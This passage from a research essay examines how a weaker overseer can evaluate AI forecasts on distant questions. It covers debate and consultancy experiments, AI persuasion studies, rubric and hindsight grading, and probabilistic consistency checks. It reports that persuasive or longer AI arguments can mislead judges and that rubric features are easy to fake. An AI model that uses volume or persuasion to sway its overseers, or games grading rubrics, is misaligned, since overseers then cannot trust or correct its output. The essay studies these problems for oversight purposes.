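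A second system may be more likely to find what the first missed if the two are different. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave 202 resolved Metaculus questions to groups of three language models. Each model made a forecast, read the forecasts and reasoning of all three, and then revised its own. With three different models that had the same background information, the logarithmic score of the group's median forecast improved from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. With three copies of one model, the score worsened slightly, from 0.525 to 0.545, but this could easily be chance.

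Schneider and Schramm ran four such comparisons, and a standard correction for that would leave this improvement just short of statistical significance. The models also saw one another's forecasts along with the reasons, so the improvement might come mostly from moving towards the other forecasts rather than from criticism. But the lack of improvement with identical models is what one would expect if copies miss the same errors, and it is a reason to use a critic from a different family of models.

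### Paying someone to find the omissions

An overseer, meaning whoever decides whether to accept the forecast, can have a second forecaster search for omissions, so that she only has to judge the ones he reports. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right.

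In the best-known experiments, the debaters can read a story that the judge can't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate helped AI judges with hard questions more than consultancy did. Stronger judges reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge who had the text. Making a lone consultant more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy.

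In a related experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant and about 77% with debate. They did nearly as well as with debate when they heard a consultant for each side and neither consultant could see the other's arguments. Most of the advantage therefore came from having the evidence for both sides, and either the debaters were poor at rebuttal or the judges gained little from reading it. For forecasts, this suggests having the second forecaster search alone, which is simpler than staging an argument.

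Debate helps less when the judge already has the relevant facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when researchers moved from questions about passages hidden from the judge to mathematics, coding and logic. Results are also mixed for systems that debate among themselves to improve a joint answer, with no judge. According to *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), several evaluations found that these systems did not reliably beat one well-prompted model or repeated sampling from it.

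In a forecast about colds, as in the hidden-passage case, if the second forecaster finds a trial that the first one missed, he can show it to the overseer, and she can read it. But unlike the story in those experiments, no document available today contains the answer, because the question is about 2040. After both forecasters have presented their facts, they may still disagree about whether adoption has a 51% or a 65% chance, and neither can quote a passage that settles it.

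It is also hard to decide how to reward the critic. If the overseer rewards each omission the critic finds, she will get a long list of trivial ones. If she bases the reward on how far the critic moves her forecast, she rewards persuasion, because she can't tell whether the change improved it.

### Judges who believe the better talker

Advice from an AI system can make people better forecasters even when the advice is poor. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people for numerical forecasts on six questions that resolved in about five weeks. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 told to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Average errors were 24% smaller than the control group's with the superforecasting assistant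 and 28% smaller with the overconfident one.

One question, about Bitcoin's computing power, heavily affected the comparison. Without it, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Participants seem to have filtered out some of the worst advice. When the researchers asked the bad assistant directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December 2023, its answer was 471% too high, yet the people using it did about as well on that question as the control group. They may have known that the number was absurd, whereas neither 51% nor 65% looks absurd as a figure for the adoption of a nasal spray.

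People do worse when the adviser tries to mislead them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to two-option questions on trivia, common illusions and future events. Across all three kinds of question, those who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell to 55.1%. These figures imply that such an adviser helps only if it argues for the right answer more than about 55% of the time.

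The participants did learn some distrust of Claude. After cases in which they stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Judges can learn distrust this way only if they sometimes know better than their adviser, so it would rarely help an overseer who is weaker than the forecaster on every question.

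More recent systems can persuade people better than elite debaters can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in written conversations about British policy. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI models still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale of agreement.

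The AI's advantage seems to come from saying more. The AI models averaged 294 words a reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had made things up.

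Judging a forecast differs from the task Hackenburg and colleagues studied. They measured opinions on policy, which have no correct answer, and their participants had no particular reason to check anything. Still, the result suggests that an overseer may find a rationale with 212 sources convincing because of its length. She could set a word limit, but a shorter rationale leaves out more considerations, and she couldn't tell which ones the forecaster had overlooked and which he had cut. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, which is too slow to help an overseer who has to approve or reject a forecast the same afternoon.

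### Nearer questions in place of the distant one

Another approach is to look for earlier events that bear on the distant question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a procedure for this. Their distant question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their answer. From these interviews they wrote 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

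These estimates show how much a forecaster expects to learn from an event. An event that would change her mind completely is of little use if it almost certainly won't occur. For the cold question, suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that a broad preventative succeeds in a phase 2 trial by 2031. She would put the halving of colds at 22% after a success and 2% otherwise, which averages to 7%. All these numbers are invented. Measured by the Brier score, the trial's expected value to her is the average squared change in her forecast:

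0.25 × (0.22 − 0.07)² + 0.75 × (0.02 − 0.07)² = 0.0075.

Learning the actual outcome in 2040 would be worth 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0651, so the trial provides about 12% of the maximum.

McCaslin and colleagues also expressed each question's value as a percentage of the maximum. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, but the percentages were small. Their best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and draw an ineffective response, reached 6.34%. The best one resolving by 2030, about AI systems that shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing, reached 3.55%. The procedure is also laborious, and eight forecasters are a small sample.

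The percentages are also forecasts, and groups with different beliefs will choose different indicators. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI ranked questions about alignment research highly, while sceptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful abilities, so an overseer who lets one side choose the indicators accepts part of that side's argument.

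Even a well-chosen indicator tests only part of the forecast. Suppose a rival agrees with the 25% chance of a successful trial and the 2% after a failure, but would say 60% after a success instead of 22%. Her overall forecast for colds is 16.5%, more than twice the first forecaster's. Both will get the same score on the trial in 2031, and its result won't show whether 22% or 60% is the right forecast after a success. The AI questions have the same limitation. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs four of the indicators with the extinction question, which stays open until 2100.

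### What a weaker overseer can establish

An overseer who knows less than the forecaster can still rule out many forecasts. Suppose she accepts the four requirements for halving colds but is sure only that each has between a 40% and 65% chance of being met. The forecast must then lie between 2.6% and 18%, so she can reject a forecaster who says 50% or one in ten thousand. That may be all the donor from the earlier example needs. But she has no grounds for preferring 7% to 12%, so she couldn't rank two good forecasters or train an AI system to be more precise.

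Her range also assumes that nothing important is missing. If her critics search and report no omission, that should reassure her only to the extent that they would have found one. She can estimate how often they would by removing an important fact from some rationales and seeing whether the critics notice. Suppose 30% of rationales lack something decisive, and her critics catch 80% of the planted omissions and raise no false alarms. After a clean report, the chance that something decisive is missing falls from 30% to about 8%. But she can only plant omissions of facts that somebody already knows, and omissions that nobody has thought of are probably harder to find. If the critics catch only half of those, the chance is still about 18%.

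## Rubrics for the quality of a forecast's reasoning

An overseer with hundreds of forecasts to judge can't hire a critic to search each one for omissions. She can instead grade the reasoning with a rubric, which lists qualities of good reasoning with a scale for scoring each. A rubric for the 7% cold forecast might cover whether the rationale compares the project with similar past ones, whether the sources support its statements, whether it seriously addresses the opposite view, and whether the number fits the reasons. A person or an AI system scores each quality and adds up the points.

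A rubric's total score is a substitute measure, used before a question resolves in place of a score against the outcome. Its usefulness depends on different raters giving the same rationale similar scores, since otherwise the score depends on who read it. It also depends on whether rationales with higher scores accompany more accurate forecasts. If a rubric gave a point for every hundred words, raters would agree almost perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't be evidence that longer rationales come with better forecasts.

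### The standards of the US intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies have had written standards for analysis since 2007, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Intelligence Community Directive 203. Congress had demanded the standards in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Under the nine standards, an analyst should describe how good her sources are, explain her uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, address what the reader needs to know, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, make accurate judgments, and use visual material where it helps.

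ODNI's *ICD 203* requires every agency to evaluate its reports against these standards. Graders score a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard (National Intelligence University, 2024). According to van Gelder's *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (2019), two raters assess a report and can discuss it until they agree, and a third rater then checks the result.

Graders can't tell whether a prediction is accurate before the outcome is known, so they have to score something else under the accuracy standard. When researchers at the University of Melbourne tested a lightly adapted version of the official scale, raters gave no points for an unclear judgment, one for a conditional judgment and two for an unconditional one. A report could therefore get full marks for accuracy even if its judgment turned out to be wrong. Scores on this standard also correlated little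 with scores on the others.

The Melbourne researchers tested whether raters agree. They recruited 15 people with experience of marking essays who had, or were studying for, research degrees in the arts and humanities. After two hours of training, each rater graded the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which is poor by a common convention. It rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Dropping the standard on visual material raised the figure for three raters to 0.76.

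These problems came with all the information needed to solve them, so agreement on real intelligence reports may be worse. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports somewhat better results. In its experiments, ratings were at least fairly reliable, novices' ratings correlated at least moderately with experts' ratings of the same reports, and training could substantially improve both results. It did not test whether good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments, which it left to a future study.

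Poor agreement between raters makes that question harder to answer, because noise in the ratings weakens any measured correlation with accuracy. Suppose a perfectly consistent rubric score would have a correlation of 0.4 with accuracy. With an intraclass correlation of 0.37, a single rater's scores would show a correlation of only 0.4 × √0.37, or about 0.24. The average of three raters' scores would show about 0.32. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between raters. If all 15 raters overlook the same flaw, the average score won't reflect it, even though the intraclass correlation may be excellent.

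### What accurate forecasters write

Research on forecasting tournaments has tested the link with accuracy more directly. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) studied tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2010 and 2020. Most questions stayed open for several weeks to about a year. One asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, and another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The second rationale uses a comparison class, a set of similar cases from which a forecaster can estimate how often such events happen.

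Karvetski and colleagues found that the best forecasters used more comparison classes in their rationales, wrote more about the past and scored higher on dialectical complexity. That score is high when a writer weighs conflicting views against each other, which the researchers distinguish from adding reasons for one side. They used software to detect comparison classes and score dialectical complexity in each forecaster's first rationale on each question. They then averaged each forecaster's scores and compared the averages with the forecaster's accuracy, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

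An earlier study by Zong and colleagues (2020) analysed rationales from Good Judgment Open. As Karvetski and colleagues summarise it, the better forecasters used tentative words such as "maybe" more often, wrote more about the past than about the present or future, quoted outside sources more, and said "I" more often than "she" or "they".

Both studies link writing habits to a person's overall accuracy, but they don't show that the rubric can distinguish that person's more accurate forecasts from the less accurate ones. A superforecaster may cite comparison classes on most questions and be accurate on most questions, yet be no more accurate on the questions where she cites them. For an overseer with one forecast from a stranger, these features mainly indicate what kind of forecaster wrote it. They may add little if the overseer already knows the forecaster's record.

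The tournament organisers also randomly assigned some forecasters to training or to teams. Both improved accuracy and made the rationales closer in style to the superforecasters'. That makes it less likely that the style merely reflects who the forecasters are, but it doesn't prove that the style improved accuracy, since training and teamwork could have done so in other ways.

The features are also easy to fake. Karvetski and colleagues trained a classifier to detect comparison classes, using 200 rationales, half of which contained one. The classifier relies on words such as "year", "average", "last" and "below", so a forecaster who knew this could write "below last year's average" without looking up any average. Participants who expected to be judged on accuracy had little reason to do this. Others, assigned at random, expected to be judged on how well their rationales followed the training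 guidelines, the first of which was to use comparison classes. They had a reason to fake them, as would a forecaster whose pay depended on the rubric.

### An AI judge in Prophet Arena

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, used a language model as the rater. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives AI models questions from the prediction market Kalshi, along with the same news sources and current market prices. Claude Sonnet 4 then grades the rationales from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

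- how well the model chooses among the sources
- how well it draws evidence from them
- how well it combines and weighs that evidence
- how well the final probability follows from the reasoning
- how well it recognises uncertainty and counterarguments.

To check the judge, human raters applied the same rubric to 170 forecasts without seeing which model had written them or how the judge had rated them. Over 94% of their ratings were within one point of the judge's, and the average difference was 0.42 points.

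The 94% is weak evidence of close agreement, because scores on a five-point scale tend to bunch together. Suppose human raters gave a 3 to 45% of rationales, a 4 to 45%, and a 2 or a 5 to 5% each. A program that gave every rationale a 3 would be within one point of the human score on 95% of them, with an average difference of 0.6. The actual difference of 0.42 would be better, but not by much. The intraclass correlation would be more informative, since it would be near zero for such a program.

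Whether the rubric predicts accuracy is a separate question. Yang and colleagues give average rubric scores and average Brier scores for each model, which allows this comparison:

| Model | Rubric score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| o3 | 3.81 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.73 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 3.73 | 0.187 |
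| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.61 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.83 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.89, so the rubric broadly identifies the better models. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between the bottom three models and the rest. Among the top eight, the correlation falls to about 0.7, and their Brier scores span only 0.013, most with a margin of error of about 0.006.

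More capable models may also write better rationales and make better forecasts without one causing the other. Comparing GPT-5 at different effort levels partly removes this problem. Between minimal and high effort, its score for combining evidence rose from 3.26 to 4.14 on a five-point scale, but its Brier score improved by only 0.004. The market prices may have hidden some of the effect of better reasoning, because a model could get a Brier score of 0.187 by repeating the price, however well it reasoned.

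To rank individual forecasts, an overseer would need to know whether the better-graded of a model's two rationales comes with the better forecast, and these averages can't show that. An example from Yang and colleagues suggests why ranking forecasts by their rationales would be difficult. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance of winning and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 79%. Both had read the same articles and mentioned the same considerations, but GPT-4o lowered its figure because of Madrid's uncertain line-up and new coach, while Gemini gave more weight to Al Hilal's injured striker. A judge can confirm that each number follows from its rationale, but this doesn't establish which is closer to the truth.

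### Grading against hindsight

Once a question has resolved, researchers can work out which events led to the outcome and count how many the forecaster had identified. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) does this with 345 resolved questions, 97 from the prediction market Polymarket and 248 based on news stories. An AI agent receives a question and a simulated date, normally halfway through the question's life, and can see only articles published before that date. The agent returns an answer, a probability and its sources. In some settings it also draws a causal graph of dated events, with arrows showing which events lead to which.

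Other AI agents with access to the outcome build a reference graph. One gathers articles about the outcome and writes an explanation of it. Another turns this into a graph of more than ten events, based on at least 20 articles, and estimates how strongly each event pushed the outcome towards Yes or No. The key events are the five with the largest estimated effects, weighted by the agent's confidence in them. A key event counts as recovered if the forecaster's graph contains an event with similar wording and a date within seven days of it. Chi and colleagues also measure source precision, the share of the forecaster's sources that appear in the reference collection.

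Six models answered questions from a set of 120. Chi and colleagues dropped any question that had opened before a model's training data ended, in case the model had already met the answer. That left 525 forecasts in each setting:

| Setting | Correct answers | Key events recovered | Source precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no graph | 58.7% | – | – |
| Graph only | 56.6% | 4.9% | – |
| Search only | 68.8% | – | 62.9% |
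| Search and graph | 64.4% | 9.8% | 58.5% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 14.4% | 68.4% |

In another setting, agents could search the live web, where they might find reports of the outcome, and they were right 88.8% of the time.

When agents that could search also drew a graph, their accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, or 23 fewer correct answers out of 525. A gap of that size could be partly chance, but all six models had lower accuracy and worse Brier scores with a graph. Agents recovered twice as many key events with search and a graph as with a graph alone. This shows that search helps agents that draw graphs, but not whether drawing a graph helps agents that can already search, because agents without a graph get no score for key events.

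Correct and incorrect forecasts differed only modestly on these measures. With search and a graph, correct forecasts recovered 10.8% of key events (an average of 0.54 out of five) and incorrect ones 8.0% (0.40). The gap in source precision was larger, at 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones, but with search alone it shrank to 63.7% against 61.5%. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the incorrect forecasts had higher source precision.

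Chi and colleagues think the remaining difficulty is turning evidence into a probability. One day before resolution, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro had recovered similar shares of the key events (12.6% and 13.3%), but GPT-4o was right 66.9% of the time and Gemini 79.6%.

The reference graphs also contain mistakes. Human annotators checked 492 of the events and accepted 68.3%. They rejected 23% for factual errors, which included wrong dates, invented events and sources that didn't support the description. They couldn't verify most of the rest. They didn't check every causal link. A forecaster might therefore lose marks for leaving out an event that never happened or made no difference.

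A reference graph can't be used to judge a forecast on an open question, because nobody can build one until the outcome is known. The graph for halving colds by 2040 would require articles that nobody has written yet. Researchers could test a rubric on short questions, grading the rationales in advance and checking those grades in hindsight, and then apply it to longer ones. They would have to assume that what makes reasoning good over three months also makes it good over fourteen years. Half of Chi and colleagues' questions ran for 86 days or less.

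Scoring with hindsight can also reward luck. Suppose a forecaster reads ten articles about why nasal sprays might fail and ten about why they might work, while a rival reads only the ten hopeful ones. If colds halve and the reference collection contains only the hopeful articles, the rival's source precision is 100% and the careful forecaster's is 50%. Scoring key events has a similar problem, because many of them happen after the forecast, and a forecaster can recover those only by guessing what will happen and roughly when. Agents recovered more key events one day before resolution, when they could read about more of them in the news.

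*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight differently, to create reference rationales for judging a model's reasoning. The models forecast series of numbers such as electricity use and share prices. Other AI agents wrote the reference rationales with knowledge of later events. Ahamed and colleagues kept a rationale only if the forecast based on it beat one that repeated the last cycle. An AI judge then scored each model's reasoning against the references.

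The judge's scores correlated at 0.70 with those of human experts, and models with higher scores made smaller errors. But some link with accuracy is built into the scores, because one of the judge's four criteria is the correctness of the forecast itself, and references were included only if they led to good forecasts.

Whether the numbers follow from the reasoning is the criterion closest to what a reader could grade in advance, but the evidence is mixed on whether this consistency tracks accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast electricity use with the help of predicted events such as holidays, its error fell from 2.85 to 1.33 (an error below 1 beats repeating the last cycle), but its score for consistency between reasoning and numbers also fell, from 4.59 to 3.20. On computer workloads, the same kind of help raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's error from 1.12 to 5.46 and lowered its consistency score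 from 2.51 to 1.54.

### High marks for bad forecasts

A fluent explanation can make a forecast worse, an effect Ahamed and colleagues call "narrative bias". When models had to write out their reasoning before forecasting Amazon's share price, the error rose from 0.715 to 1.114 because the reasoning included made-up causes for movements that were mostly noise. But explicit reasoning reduced Gemini 3 Pro's error from 1.037 to 0.834 on solar power, which follows regular patterns. A judge who always rewards a clear causal story would therefore sometimes reward reasoning that makes forecasts less accurate.

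According to Karvetski and colleagues, earlier research found a weak but consistent link between longer rationales and greater accuracy. This makes sense for human volunteers, since someone who writes more may have worked harder. But a language model can easily generate another thousand words, so the length of its rationale is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

The rationale may also have played no part in producing the number. A forecaster can pick 7% by instinct and then look for reasons, and people's later accounts of how they reached a judgment are unreliable. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they asked AI models for structured reasoning that their judge could grade. The models' Brier scores changed very little compared with the ordinary prompt, and the researchers concluded that the request had mainly produced a structured summary, not better forecasting. Anyone applying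 a rubric would then be grading the summary, and finding out what produced the number may require evidence from the model's internal states.

Raters can also share the forecaster's blind spots. In Prophet Arena, Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models judged. It ranked itself eighth out of eleven, so it showed no obvious favouritism, but it may still have overlooked whatever its own forecasts missed. A different model trained on much the same text could have the same problem. In the cold forecast, a judge who also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up medicine might award full marks for considering alternatives. Adding more judges of the same kind would raise the measured agreement without revealing the omission.

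Researchers could discover these faults by comparing rubric scores with outcomes, but good reasoning is often followed by a bad result. If colds halve, the 7% forecast gets a very poor Brier score even if its rationale was sensible. The effect of luck averages out only over many questions. If the correlation between rubric scores and accuracy, as measured by Brier scores on individual forecasts, is 0.1, researchers need about 400 independent forecasts to show that the correlation is above zero by the two-standard-error test. For a correlation of 0.05, they need about 1,600.

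### Using a rubric as a screen

Even if all these objections are right, a rubric can still help screen out the worst work. It can do this without distinguishing a 3.9 from a 3.6, as long as very low scores go with poor forecasts. Prophet Arena supports that link. The three models with rubric scores below 3 also had the three worst Brier scores of the eleven, though GPT-4o's was only 0.001 worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash's. This is evidence for rejecting weak forecasters, but the evidence for rejecting individual forecasts is weaker. The best of it is that source precision differed between Chi and colleagues' correct and incorrect forecasts, but that comparison depends on hindsight.

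A screen will probably work best on faults a rater can check against something outside the rationale. Paid members of the public reviewed Chi and colleagues' reference graphs. They rejected 60 of the 492 events because the cited article didn't support the description, and 26 because they could find no credible evidence that the event had happened as described. They were checking events rather than forecasts, but an overseer could ask people to check a rationale's sources in the same way. Two raters should also agree more easily on whether an article supports a sentence than on whether an argument is "good" or "excellent".

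Rejecting forecasts for such faults means rejecting some that will prove accurate. The cold forecast's claim that $500 million was far too little rested partly on a misreading of Intercept's plan. A rater could have noticed the mistake by opening the launch announcement, and she would have been right to send the rationale back for correction, even if the probability stayed at 7%.

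## Consistency between forecasts and between revisions

A rubric depends on somebody's judgment of the reasoning, but an overseer can also test the 7% cold forecast with arithmetic alone. She can get related probabilities from the same forecaster and check whether they are consistent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability. She can do this as soon as she has the numbers, whether the questions resolve next month or in 2040.

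### Rules that hold whatever happens

The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, so a forecaster who gives a 7% chance that colds will fall by at least half must give a 93% chance that they won't. The same rule applies to any partition, meaning a set of events of which exactly one must happen. For example, colds will fall by at least half, fall by less than half, or not fall, so those three probabilities must add up to 100%. Other events are nested, meaning that one implies the other. A fall of at least half implies a fall of at least a quarter, so a fall of at least a quarter must be at least as likely.

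Conditional forecasts have to fit together too. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. In the invented phase 2 trial example used earlier, the forecaster gives the trial a 25% chance of success. She gives a 22% chance that colds halve if it succeeds and a 2% chance that they halve if it fails. She must therefore give 0.25 × 22% = 5.5% to a success followed by a halving, and 0.75 × 2% = 1.5% to a failure followed by a halving. Her overall forecast that colds halve has to be 5.5% + 1.5% = 7%.

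A forecaster who breaks one of these rules, and who will bet at her stated probabilities, loses money to anyone who notices. Suppose she gives 9% to colds halving by 2035 and 7% to colds halving by 2040. A trader buys a ticket from her for seven cents that pays a dollar if colds halve by 2040. He also sells her a ticket for nine cents that pays a dollar if they halve by 2035. He is two cents ahead before anything happens, and he can't lose it:

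| Colds first halve | His 2040 ticket pays him | He pays on her 2035 ticket | His total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | $1 | $1 | $0.02 |
| After 2035, by 2040 | $1 | nothing | $1.02 |
| Not by 2040 | nothing | nothing | $0.02 |

Philosophers call such a combination of bets a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that nobody can construct one against a set of probabilities exactly when a single probability distribution could have produced them all. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this result to language models. A distribution can meet this condition and still fit the world badly. For example, it is consistent to give an event a 3% chance of happening by 2035 and a 7% chance by 2040, but it is also consistent to give it 30% and 70%.

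The size of a violation also matters. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model put 40.00% on a quantity falling between −1 and 0, 38.33% on its falling between 0 and 1, and 81.67% on its falling between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 78.33%, which is 3.34 points less than the third. The paper measures the violation by the distance to the nearest consistent set of forecasts, which here changes each number by about 1.1 points. Adding forecasts of more events can increase this distance but never reduce it. An overseer can't find any inconsistency in the 7% alone, but may find several after collecting thirty related forecasts.

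### Ten checks on AI forecasters

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) introduced the idea of judging AI systems this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, as a way to find mistakes in systems that might be better than any human judge. They found a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, which is impossible.

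In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks to test whether such mistakes go with poor accuracy. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024. GPT-4o combined them into sets of logically related questions, and another model call removed sets that didn't have the intended logic. Eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, then answered each question in a set separately. That matters because a model that sees the whole set at once can make the numbers agree.

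Paleka and colleagues measured violations in two ways. One, the arbitrage measure, is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by treating the forecaster's probabilities as market prices. A trader who moves a price from f to p later receives ln(p/f) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 7% to a halving of colds and, when asked separately, 98% to no halving, which add up to 105%. The trader does best by moving the prices to 3.8% and 96.2%, earning about 1.6 cents either way. Probabilities of 50% and 55% also add up to 105%, but would earn him only a quarter of a cent. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the guaranteed profit reached one cent, which is about what 50% and 60% would earn.

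Their frequentist measure allows for random error. A forecaster who simulated the future many times and reported how often each event occurred would give slightly inconsistent numbers by chance. The measure is the number of standard deviations by which the inconsistency in the actual forecasts exceeds that chance level.

The table lists the ten checks and the correlation, across forecasters, between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

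| Check | What must hold | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
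| Or | "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A given B" and "A given not-B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

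The combined correlations were higher with the frequentist measure, at 0.85 for the forecasting sites and 0.66 for the news questions. The 0.92 for the conditional check is probably partly luck, since it is the highest of forty correlations for individual checks. But both conditional checks did well on both sets of questions and by both measures. Negation, the simplest check, had a negative correlation on the news questions.

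Some of the link between consistency and accuracy exists because stronger models tend to be better at both. To see how well a general test of ability would predict accuracy, Paleka and colleagues also correlated Brier scores with the models' error rates on a multiple-choice exam of college subjects. Those correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the combined figures in the table. Paleka and colleagues tested a limited selection of models and left out any that did worse than always saying 50%. As with the rubrics, each data point is a forecaster rather than a forecast, so the results support using consistency to compare AI systems but not to rank one system's forecasts.

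A forecaster who knows nothing can pass seven of the ten checks by giving 50% to every yes-or-no question. She passes negation, for example, because she also gives 50% to each question's negation, and her Brier score is always 0.25. She fails the two conditional checks, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. She also fails "but", because her probabilities for A and "B without A" add up to 100%, while she gives "A or B" 50%. These three checks had the highest correlations on the news questions. With so few forecasters this may be a coincidence, but one would expect a check to correlate only weakly with accuracy if a forecaster can pass it by always saying 50%.

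She could pass all ten checks with a little arithmetic. If she treats every basic question as the toss of a separate fair coin, she can give 25% to "A and B", 75% to "A or B" and 50% to "A given B". Her forecasts would then be fully consistent, but her Brier score on the basic questions would still be 0.25. Paleka and colleagues expect that it is difficult to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. That may be true of current language models, but a consistent picture can still be inaccurate.

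Consistency checks are useful for distant questions because they work immediately. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 question sets built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. They hope the correlation between consistency and accuracy extends to longer horizons, but they measured it on questions that resolved within a few months.

### Repairing the numbers

Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate, even if inconsistent forecasters are less accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the trader's prices. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A repair can leave forecasts inconsistent even on the check it uses. If a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording and 70% to a rewording of the rewording, averaging neighbours produces about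 55% and 65%, which still disagree.

Geometry does guarantee some improvement from a complete repair. Take the forecaster who gave 9% to a halving by 2035 and 7% to a halving by 2040. The nearest consistent pair is 8% and 8%. Whatever happens, the two Brier scores for that pair have a lower total:

| Colds first halve | Total for 9% and 7% | Total for 8% and 8% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 1.6930 | 1.6928 |
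| After 2035, by 2040 | 0.8730 | 0.8528 |
| Not by 2040 | 0.0130 | 0.0128 |

This works because the outcomes, written as ones and zeros, always form a consistent set, and moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set can't take them further from any other consistent set. But the guaranteed gain is only the squared distance moved, which here is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002, and it applies only to the total score. If colds don't halve, the change from 7% to 8% slightly worsens the score on the 2040 question, which may be the only one anyone cares about.

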